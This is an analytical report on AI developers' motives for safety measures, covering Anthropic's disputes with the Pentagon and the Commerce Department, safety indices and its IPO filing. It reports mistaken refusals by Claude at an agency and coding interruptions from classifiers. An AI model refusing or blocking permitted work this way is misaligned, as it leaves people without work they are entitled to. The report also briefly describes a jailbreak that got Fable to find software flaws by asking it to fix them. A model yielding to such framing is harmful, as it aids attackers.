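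The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the California court says was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model rather than the government version. Anthropic had since dealt with the problem. Mistaken refusals can therefore do more harm to a developer than annoying its customers, because the government can present them as evidence that its product is unreliable.

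The courts also disagreed about why the government made the designation. The California judge attributed it to Anthropic's public criticism. The appeals court found "no causal connection" between the company's public statements and the designation, and attributed it to the failed contract talks, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). If the California judge was right, a developer that objected quietly might have kept its restrictions and lost only the contract. The appeals court's explanation implies that insisting on the restrictions was enough to trigger the designation, which gives every government supplier a commercial reason to drop such restrictions.

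On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the administration replied that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks this one will probably succeed, because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

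For now, the California injunction blocks the first designation and the government-wide measures that went with it, but the second lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its own contracts. According to Mondaq, contractors need not remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

The government intervened again in June 2026, this time because it considered Anthropic's safeguards too weak. On 12 June, three days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the Commerce Department placed Fable and Mythos 5 under export control. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

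The order required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Under American law, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology counts as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic would have needed licences covering all its foreign users. Businesses had also built the models into their own software, where a request might come from anyone. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers the same day and left its older models running.

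The two sides disagreed about the reason. The government cited national security. Anthropic said officials had described a narrow jailbreak, in which users could get Fable to find weaknesses in software by asking it to fix flaws, and had given only oral evidence for it. It added that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Steptoe cites an Axios report that Amazon warned the White House after its researchers got past the safeguards, and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud service, so the warning put some of its revenue at risk, though it also develops competing models.

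Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, agreed with the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems very concerning. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the rule on foreigners inside the country "just absurd", and security specialists led by Alex Stamos argued that the order took the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it.

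The government lifted its controls in stages. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from a publisher whose founder sits on Amazon's board, reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" and said Anthropic had committed to working with the government on standards for testing models' security. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against the technique Amazon had found. Fable returned on 1 July, and was back on the main cloud services soon afterwards.

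Users complained about the extra interruptions to routine coding. Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work and extended subscribers' full access to Fable until 12 July.

In this episode, voluntary safeguards are unusually easy to tell apart from those added under government pressure. Anthropic chose the broad classifiers before launch, when no rule required them. It added the stricter cybersecurity classifier in June, only after the government had taken the product off the market. Commerce explains that addition almost entirely, since Anthropic could not sell the model without satisfying the government. Anthropic relaxed the cybersecurity restrictions in September, possibly because the pressure had weakened or the technology had improved.

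The Pentagon objected that Anthropic had too many restrictions, and less than four months later the Commerce Department objected that it had too few. Anthropic could not have avoided both disputes simply by being more or less cautious. By summer, OpenAI faced this kind of pressure too, as it had to show the government its GPT-5.6 models before their general release in July.

### The charge of regulatory capture

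Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or a company within it, gets regulators to serve its interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, alleged that people were using frightening studies to get freely available models regulated out of existence.

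The economic reasoning is sound because many compliance costs are fixed, so they take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. A compliance programme that costs $5 million a year would take 5 per cent of a company's revenue if it earned $100 million, but only 0.01 per cent if it earned $50 billion. A leading developer with no interest in safety might therefore still welcome such a law.

SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, does not fit the charge very well. As Amodei pointed out in reply to Sacks, the law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It therefore burdens Anthropic and its large competitors most. A developer with $600 million in revenue would still spend a larger share of it on the same programme (about 0.8 per cent) than the largest developers would, so the law gives them some advantage over developers just above the threshold.

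Anthropic's defenders also reply that its positions have cost it business. It lost Pentagon work, and Amodei says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to sell to companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The Pentagon dispute is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic's safety positions are all a scheme to burden competitors, because its military restrictions did not bind other developers and OpenAI gained from them. It is much weaker evidence about Anthropic's support for state laws, which Sacks was criticising, because a company can lose money on one policy while hoping to gain from another.

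Warning about the dangers of AI also exposes a company to attack. In November 2026, a think tank aligned with Trump used Anthropic's statements about the threats from frontier AI to support the Pentagon in court, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026). Anthropic also warns investors of political backlash in its prospectus. A company planning to profit from fear of AI would have to weigh these risks, which were harder to foresee in 2023 than in 2026.

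The best evidence of regulatory capture would be a developer lobbying for costly rules that don't exempt small companies, or for rules that its own products already meet and its competitors' products can't. Anthropic's safety framework gave it a head start in complying with laws that require one. But OpenAI and Google also had frameworks, so the advantage over its closest competitors was small.

### Lobbying on both sides

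Disclosures to Congress show that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and Anthropic spent $720,000. In 2025 each spent about $3 million, while Meta spent more than $26 million across all its businesses. These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on, including chips, energy and government contracts, so they do not show how much was spent lobbying for or against safety rules.

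Election spending is larger and easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes separate state rules for AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Neither sum covers everything its side spent.

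Anthropic's gift equaled slightly more than five hours of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so its size is weak evidence of how much the company cares. The gift's political aim is better evidence, because Anthropic supported candidates likely to regulate its own industry while the administration that buys its products opposed state laws. A company seeking only government contracts would have had good reason to stay out of the campaign, unless it expected the resulting laws to hurt its competitors more than itself.

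OpenAI's position is less clear. It has published a safety framework and signed the EU code, but in August 2025 it asked California's governor to treat companies that met federal or European standards as complying with the state's rules. A company might want this to avoid stricter law or just to avoid duplicate paperwork. Brockman also made his donations personally, and some of his employees took a different side in the Pentagon dispute, where OpenAI and Google staff, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting their competitor Anthropic.

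### Which timing would separate the motives

Political motives can mix profit and altruism. A developer that believes AI is dangerous will want laws that bind everyone, and the same laws protect it from being undercut by less careful competitors. It may sincerely want its own government to have the best technology and also want to be paid for supplying it. Loyalty and resentment matter too. In an internal message that reached the press, Amodei wrote that the administration disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. The California court concluded that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic.

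Because the same measure can serve several motives, its timing is often more informative than its content.

| Explanation | When the measure should appear | When it should end | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Shortly before enforcement | When the rule ends | Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 |
| Preventing a law | When a bill gains support | When the threat passes | No clear case, since frameworks survived the veto of SB 1047 |
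| Burdening rivals | Before the company lobbies to make it compulsory | When it no longer gives an advantage | Support for SB 53, weakened by the exemption for smaller companies |
| Conviction | Before any rule or threat | Only if the company changes its mind | The two military restrictions |

A company that believes in a safety measure and one that hopes the measure will burden its rivals would both adopt it early and then ask the government to require it of everyone. If the law fails to pass, the first company should keep the measure, while the second would have lost its reason to pay for it.

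The RAISE Act will be a poor test of whether laws change what developers do when it takes effect in January 2027, because developers that comply with SB 53 already do most of what RAISE requires. Repealing a law would be a much better test. If Congress overrode the state laws, a developer that publishes its framework only to comply could stop. The EU code would still apply to companies that sell in Europe, so the clearest changes would be in measures that go beyond the code, such as telling California about incidents that European regulators had not asked about.

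## Differences between developers that face the same market

If developers adopted safety measures only for their value to customers, companies selling similar models to similar customers should adopt similar measures. In the decision rule *C* < *R* + *L* + *G* + *S*, a shared market makes the revenue from a measure, *R*, roughly the same for each company. The other terms can differ. A richer company has more to lose from an accident, a company in Paris answers to different regulators from one in Beijing, and a company whose researchers care about safety gains more by keeping them happy. Differences between rivals therefore count against the strict version of the commercial account, but the broad version can often explain them.

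When developers behave alike, the cause is also ambiguous. Chalkidis found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba all define alignment around helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Customer demand could explain this, since customers want all three, but so could the fact that the companies read each other's papers and hire each other's staff.

### Sixteen companies with the same promises

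*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored each company from its public documents up to the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

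OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. The other ten companies averaged 41 per cent, and Apple came last with 13. The top six were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. The forum publishes guidance that may have helped them, but the companies that founded it were probably more interested in safety to begin with.

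The answers to individual questions fit the commercial explanation better than the totals do. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only five published safety evaluations, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind of risk the commitments listed. Product value explains the one kind of report that every company published, but not why some companies also published safety evaluations or tested for more risks than others.

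A company that did not disclose a measure scored zero for it, even where secrecy was sensible. This mattered most for the protection of model weights, the commitment with the lowest average score. The paper gives that average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, because Palantir gets no points for weight security in the text but full marks in the table. The watermarking scores are also misleading. Eight companies that made no audio or image models got all four points for marking AI-generated audio and images, which is as many as Apple got in total. The study also does not compare the companies' behaviour with what they would have done anyway, so it can't show whether the promises changed it.

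### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, including xAI, Mistral and three Chinese developers that Wang and colleagues did not score. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, using public documents, outside benchmarks, press reports and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. They judged against absolute standards and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. These are the overall scores and the grades in three of the areas:

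| Developer | Overall score (A+ = 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D− |

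Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is only slightly more than one step on the grading scale, so different weights might have removed it. Different weights are much less likely to explain the gap between the top three and the bottom five. That gap remains if we leave out information sharing and average the other five letter grades, which changes the order only by moving Alibaba ahead of Z.ai.

The remaining grades still depend heavily on what companies disclose, and the institute had to assume that their official reports were true. The current harms area relies least on disclosure because it includes tests that outsiders run on the models. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta in that area, partly because reviewers marked Meta down over child safety. Meta therefore ranks higher overall in good part because of its published documents.

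The raters' own views also affect the grades. Companies can earn credit for answering the institute's questionnaire and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. One reviewer, David Krueger, initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. No company scored above D+ for existential safety, where the grade depends on what a reviewer considers a credible plan for controlling future systems. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

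The Future of Life Institute (2026) says in its summary of the index that it wants to create reputational pressure on companies. If it succeeds, a better grade becomes an indirect payoff, and some companies may adopt measures to improve their grades.

### Four measures side by side

The index's appendix also records whether each developer's system card for a recent flagship model describes tests in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, misalignment, and manipulation. The first column below shows how many of these areas each card covers, and the other columns give dates for measures described in earlier sections. A dash means there is no confirmed example, though the company may still be doing some work of that kind.

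| Developer | Areas tested, out of five | Misuse classifier | Interpretability | Model welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 (Claude Opus 4.7, 2026) | May 2025 | Used in audits by 2025 | Ending conversations, August 2025 |
| OpenAI | 4 (GPT-5.5, 2026) | April 2025 | Research by 2023 | — |
| Google DeepMind | 5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) | By 2026 | Probes in Gemini by 2026 | Job advertisement, April 2025 |
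| Meta | 4 (Muse Spark, April 2026) | — | — | — |
| xAI | 4 (Grok 4.1, November 2025) | — | — | — |
| Mistral | 0 (Mistral Large 3) | — | — | — |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai | 0 (Qwen 3.5 Max, V4 and GLM-5, 2026) | — | — | — |

The number of areas covered overstates xAI's testing effort, because the company relied largely on existing sets of questions and exercises. OpenAI covered the same number of areas, but its cybersecurity tests alone included 15 simulated networks for the model to attack.

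Z.ai published GLM-5's score on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds flaws in open-source software, but not as part of a risk assessment. Anthropic uses the same test to judge whether Claude could be dangerous. A high score helps sell a model to programmers, so developers have a commercial reason to publish it. A developer that treats the score as a warning might have to restrict the model, which brings no commercial reward.

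The leaders were most alike in what they left out of their reports. None of the nine companies reported an uplift trial with human volunteers for the model the Future of Life Institute assessed. Anthropic had run such trials for Claude Opus 4.6, the previous version, and OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised one since GPT-5. A likely reason is that these trials are slow and expensive.

### Why companies in one market differ

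Founders' beliefs could explain Anthropic's position, since many of its early staff left OpenAI with strong views on safety. But a founder's stated beliefs are, on their own, a poor guide to what a company does. Elon Musk supported California's SB 1047, a strict bill that the governor vetoed, yet reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his company, xAI.

Changes within a company are more informative, because its country and main business stay the same. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth in the index's previous edition. In the next edition, seven months later, Meta ranked fourth and xAI seventh. Meta had published a fuller safety framework, and reviewers noticed that it took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership. This suggests that leaders matter, but Meta also had new legal deadlines to meet and a more capable model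 to assess.

Corporate structure explains less of the difference in grades. Anthropic has a trust with a formal role in its governance, and a non-profit has controlled OpenAI, but Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary public company and came third. Google and Meta scored lower than Anthropic despite having far more assets, although Shavell's argument about assets might lead one to expect wealthier companies to score higher. However, a grade for overall safety is only a rough measure of the care a company takes to prevent catastrophes.

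The scores from Wang and colleagues give little support to the idea that business customers demand more safety than consumers do. IBM, Salesforce, Cohere and Palantir, which sell mainly to organisations, all scored below Meta, whose products are mostly for consumers. The comparison is imperfect because some of the commitments made little sense for companies that mainly build on other developers' models.

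Releasing weights openly gives a developer a practical reason to skip classifiers. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the developer's filters, so a classifier protects only the copies that the developer hosts. But testing before launch becomes more important, because the developer cannot recall the model, so open release does not justify the missing tests at Mistral and the Chinese companies.

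A developer well behind the frontier can argue that its model adds little to the danger from models already available. Such a developer also has less money for tests and attracts less scrutiny. This explanation fits DeepSeek, which was outside the top ten for capability when the institute chose its companies. It fits xAI less well, because xAI reported that Grok 4.1's cyber skills were similar to those of other frontier models.

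National law explains much of the pattern in the Chinese companies' grades. Chinese rules require security assessments before launch and control what chatbots may say, but no binding national rule specifically covers frontier risks. Alibaba and Z.ai got a C− for current harms and an F for risk assessment, roughly what one would expect from companies that do little more than the law requires. Mistral is harder to explain this way, because it came last despite being based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest rules on frontier AI. However, EU enforcement began two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, so the next edition will be a better test of the law's effect.

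Nine companies are too few to separate these six explanations statistically. Even if each explanation were a yes or no, there would be 64 combinations, and nine companies could cover at most nine. Several explanations also apply to the same companies. The four without a published safety framework are all based outside the United States, all release model weights, and mostly trail the American leaders. Any or all of these facts could explain why they haven't published one.

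Anthropic and OpenAI are the closest match. Both are American, sell their best models without releasing the weights, and compete for many of the same customers. They introduced classifiers within about a month of each other and run similar dangerous-capability tests. Similar liability and regulatory risks could explain this, and so could beliefs shared through the companies' common history. They differ more over model welfare and over the military restrictions that led to Anthropic losing its Pentagon work. Product value cannot easily explain these differences, and the most likely cause is the values of each company's leaders.

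### How measures spread

If commerce drives adoption, a costly measure should spread once it becomes cheap, customers or officials expect it, or a law requires it. Safety frameworks spread roughly this way. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted them first, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon followed around the Seoul summit or its February 2025 deadline. xAI's current framework dates from August 2025. By June 2026, five of the nine companies in the index had a safety framework.

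Expectation alone did not lead every developer to publish a framework. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had also promised one at Seoul, with no penalty for breaking the promise. Neither had published one 16 months after the deadline.

Developers adopted stronger safeguards against biological weapons before those safeguards were cheap. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) notes that several companies added them in 2025, when tests could not rule out that new models would help novices. Anthropic added its safeguards before it had published its low-cost design. In April 2026, Meta added safeguards to Muse Spark because it similarly could not rule out that the model would contribute to a chemical or biological attack without them. The leading developers' models had reached a similar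 level of danger within about a year, which explains the timing better than falling costs do. By the time Meta acted, California's SB 53 also required it to follow its own framework.

Low cost has not been enough to get safety measures widely adopted either. Publishing a whistleblowing policy costs almost nothing, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had done it. Anthropic was also the only one of the nine to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions its chatbot receives) and a description of how its models should behave. Some companies may withhold such documents for fear of drawing complaints or helping competitors. But Anthropic and OpenAI face the same risks and published their whistleblowing policies anyway.

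Retreats from safety commitments also spread among developers. Reviewers found that Google DeepMind had in effect abandoned its commitment to pause and that Meta had weakened its own, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets their report as a sign that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. The four companies also dropped their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, though Anthropic kept its two restrictions. Competition explains these retreats well, because a ban on military work or a promise to pause gives an advantage to rivals that have made no such commitment.

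External auditing may be the next measure to spread. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI let in outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026, and that in December the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. The White House Accord that called for these auditors is voluntary, but the government had already forced one developer to take its best model off the market. If Meta and xAI hire auditors just before the deadline, government pressure will explain their decision much better than customer demand.

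## What companies tell investors, staff and customers about their motives

Leaders' values probably explain some of the differences between Anthropic and OpenAI. Leaders describe those values to investors, employees and customers. How far to trust what they say depends on whom they want to persuade and what they would lose by saying something false.

Bayes' rule shows how much it matters whether a statement will lose a company customers. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere about its values or to act only for profit. If 95 per cent of sincere companies and 90 per cent of profit-driven ones would describe themselves as driven by values, hearing that description raises the observer's estimate that the company is sincere from 50 to only 51 per cent. If the company instead says something that will lose it customers, and 30 per cent of sincere companies would do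 so compared with 5 per cent of profit-driven ones, the estimate rises to 86 per cent.

### Why a prospectus is better evidence than an interview

Anthropic's most formal account of itself is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October. An S-1 contains the prospectus, which describes a company to investors before its initial public offering (IPO). Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the filing contains an important false statement or a misleading omission, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

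Investors bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares at an offer price of $83 each, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If a false statement came to light and brought the shares down to 10 per cent below the offer price, those buyers could claim about $8.1 billion. A fall from the opening price of $111.50 to $90 would give them no claim under section 11, which measures losses from no higher than the offer price.

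SEC staff also review drafts and can ask a company to substantiate its business claims or say more about its risks, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains. Anthropic submitted its first draft confidentially on 1 June and amended it five times before the public filing. It then added third-quarter results on 2 November and a price range on 10 November. Section 11 liability applies to the final version, so wording that reporters found in earlier drafts carries less weight.

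Even the final version is weak evidence of motive, because courts punish a false revenue figure much more readily than an insincere statement of purpose. A company is normally liable for a statement of belief only if it didn't hold the belief or if it made the statement misleading by leaving out facts. Vague praise of its own values is almost impossible to prove false.

Warnings are easy to give for a different reason, because naming a risk helps protect the company if the harm occurs. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing and 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). The IPO specialist Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. The extra length of Anthropic's section could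 reflect candour, an unusually dangerous product or cautious lawyers.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

In a letter to prospective shareholders, Anthropic's founders call the company "deeply values-driven". The company's statements about money are more informative. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a September draft in which Anthropic said it believed the market would reward reliable, trustworthy and secure AI, but also called its safety work resource-intensive and the returns on it unclear. Anthropic therefore expected some payoff from safety but did not claim to know that it would cover the cost.

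The draft gave no figure for safety spending. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic had earlier put safety's share of its research computing at about 6 per cent, based on one week in July. That figure presumably leaves out the classifiers that run on customers' requests.

Anthropic also told investors that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, and that frequent, overlapping releases are part of staying at the frontier. By that reasoning, any safety measure that delays a model reduces sales. But The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning in the October filing that Anthropic might discover a model's abilities only after releasing it, and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense". A developer interested only in profit would therefore accept some delay for testing to avoid that expense.

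The 30-day data storage rule is the filing's clearest example of a safety measure that put customers off. Mowshowitz points to a discussion of the rule on page 49, and counts it among the reasons Anthropic struggled against competitors in the third quarter. Revenue still grew by 47 per cent that quarter, so any lost sales slowed the company's growth without stopping it. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the company relaxed the rule for enterprise customers on 23 November.

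In its risk section for investors, Anthropic describes most dangers to the public as dangers to its business. For example, it expects more incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation if its models advance too quickly for adequate safeguards. It adds that a serious incident at any frontier developer could cause a backlash against the whole industry. This gives Anthropic a commercial interest in its rivals' safety, but its own safety work brings a smaller return because it can still suffer for another company's mistake. The section doesn't show that Anthropic's leaders care only about the business, because its purpose is to tell investors what might reduce the value of their shares.

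*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a warning that no single insurer could cover the harm from an AI catastrophe, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either. Even compulsory insurance might therefore not solve Shavell's judgment-proof problem for a frontier developer.

Some of the political harms that Anthropic warned investors about had already begun. It told them that its public positions on safety could bring investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions that affect its employees, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek summary of a Politico report. Nolan adds that Anthropic expects the Pentagon dispute to make some customers delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts,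 even if it wins in court. Anthropic kept taking such positions after the harms began, which is better evidence of conviction than the warnings are.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He reads Anthropic as wanting credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. If he is right, the filing understates the company's conviction, because prospective investors don't want to hear that the company might sacrifice their returns. A speech to people worried about AI would tend to overstate it. But if Anthropic's leaders had already decided on a sacrifice large enough to matter to investors, hiding it could itself have been a misleading omission. More likely, they had made no such plan in October, or thought their general warnings covered it.

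OpenAI said in June that it had confidentially submitted its own S-1 and had not decided when to go public (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Because the draft is confidential, outsiders cannot compare it with Anthropic's prospectus.

### Who could stop the spending

A listed company's shareholders can normally replace directors who spend too much on safety. One of Anthropic's two protections against this is its status as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose stated in its charter. Willison (2026) found from copies of the charter that the 2021 version committed Anthropic to develop advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions refer to humanity's long-term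 benefit.

Neither version defines "responsibly" or requires any particular spending on safety. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so people harmed by a model can't. Both versions also make developing advanced AI part of the purpose, so directors would find it awkward to justify stopping altogether.

Voting power is the stronger protection. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's mission, holds another that lets it elect four of the seven directors. Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the Trust. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the Trust if employees side with them, and the Trust will take control only once enough founders have left. He thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

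This structure lets the founders spend on safety against shareholders' wishes, but it doesn't oblige them to, and it doesn't reduce the company's bills. By 10 November Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Four quarters at the third quarter's revenue would bring in $67.8 billion. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the IPO, so it could survive a long delay to a model, but not many years without growth, whoever controls the votes.

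In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because of its public-benefit duty. The company then sold the shares above its planned range of $70 to $78, and they opened 34 per cent above the sale price. If the duty did lower the price, demand for a fast-growing AI company hid the effect.

### Whether researchers stay for safety

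Anthropic's founders present their commitment to the mission as a competitive advantage that helps them attract talented people, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. They also warn that drifting from the mission under competitive pressure could damage the culture on which the company's success depends. Anthropic has therefore told investors that it expects the indirect payoff that economists model as staff retention. Its leaders knew of this benefit when they chose any safety measure from October 2026 on, or earlier.

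The payoff could be large. Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months came to $6.6 million per employee, or $26.4 million for four employees. That is slightly more than the catastrophe safeguard's $25 million shortfall in the earlier invented example. The average is a crude guide, because most revenue would continue if four people left, but losing a few leading researchers could cost far more than their average share.

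It is harder to find out how many would leave. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026, but their signatures don't show how many would resign over the views in it. People with similar fears also make different choices. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the probability that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and that a former colleague, Jacob Coxon, had expressed a similar view. Hubinger was still at Anthropic. Coxon had quit earlier in September, before his equity vested, according to NDTV. Giving up shares is costly, which makes Coxon's sincerity hard to doubt. Staying isn't evidence that Hubinger is insincere, since a researcher who expects a disaster may stay to help prevent it.

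OpenAI's history suggests that a developer can lose many safety specialists and still prosper. By one former employee's estimate, it had lost nearly half its long-term safety specialists after the Superalignment resignations and later departures, yet in November 2026 it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The threat of resignation may matter more at Anthropic, where safety was part of the reason many people joined. All seven founders are still there, which Anthropic tells investors is unusual in the industry, though each also has a fortune tied to the company.

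Anthropic's listing will make its employees' choices more informative. Employees other than founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day, and most other restrictions on sales end within 180 days. People who no longer need the salary can more easily leave over a broken promise. If the company weakened a safeguard in late 2027 and its safety researchers stayed, that would be much better evidence of how much safeguards help it keep staff than anything they sign while their shares are locked up.

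### What buyers mean by safety

Anthropic tells customers that safety and quality go together. At an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington, Amodei said that Anthropic could make its models safe, secure and reliable, with fewer hallucinations (confident false statements), and that this did not conflict with having the best model, CIO Dive reported. Fortune quotes him on "synergies" between safety work and models that appeal to businesses, because businesses value trust and reliability. In an information sheet, Anthropic describes research into the inner workings of its models as a way to keep AI reliable for businesses.

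In these statements, companies use "safety" to cover both reliability and protection against misuse. A bank that buys a model with fewer hallucinations gets the benefit itself. If it paid 5 per cent more for a model with better safeguards against biological weapons, nearly all the benefit would go to other people. Even a bank that feared a pandemic would therefore have little reason to pay more on its own.

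The limited evidence from buyers supports the same conclusion. *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, from the technology analyst firm Futurum Group, refers to recent surveys in which buyers reported persistent problems with reliability and security. That shows demand for a dependable product but none for protection against catastrophe. Customers' response to data retention is stronger evidence than a survey because real purchases depended on it. Anthropic asked them to accept a safeguard that mainly protected other people, and many objected until the company changed it.

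Such objections can influence a developer when they come from large customers. Five customers accounted for 25 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each. Losing one of them over a safeguard would cost Anthropic far more than any published estimate of the safeguard's running cost.

Individual users have less bargaining power, but Anthropic counts on them to recommend Claude at work. In a passage quoted by The New Republic, Anthropic says that people who like the product promote it within their organisations, which leads to contracts for whole teams and then whole companies. If Claude Fable 5 would not answer a biologist's questions, Anthropic might therefore have lost a laboratory's business as well as one subscription. This raises the commercial cost of broad classifiers and makes it less likely that Anthropic chose them to please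 customers.

A better survey would offer buyers two versions of the same model at different prices, one with fewer errors and the other with independently tested safeguards against biological weapons. If buyers paid extra only for fewer errors, Anthropic's statement that the market rewards safety would hold for reliability but not for the kind of measures that matter most in testing whether commerce explains what developers adopt.

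### When both motives recommend the same act

In December 2025 Amodei argued that businesses want models people can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Both claims may be true. Whether sincere or cynical, an executive would make the commercial argument to customers and the moral argument to researchers, because those are the arguments that persuade each group. When a measure is both profitable and in line with an executive's convictions, outsiders can't tell from these statements which motive led to its adoption. The executive may not know either, because they have never had to choose between the two.

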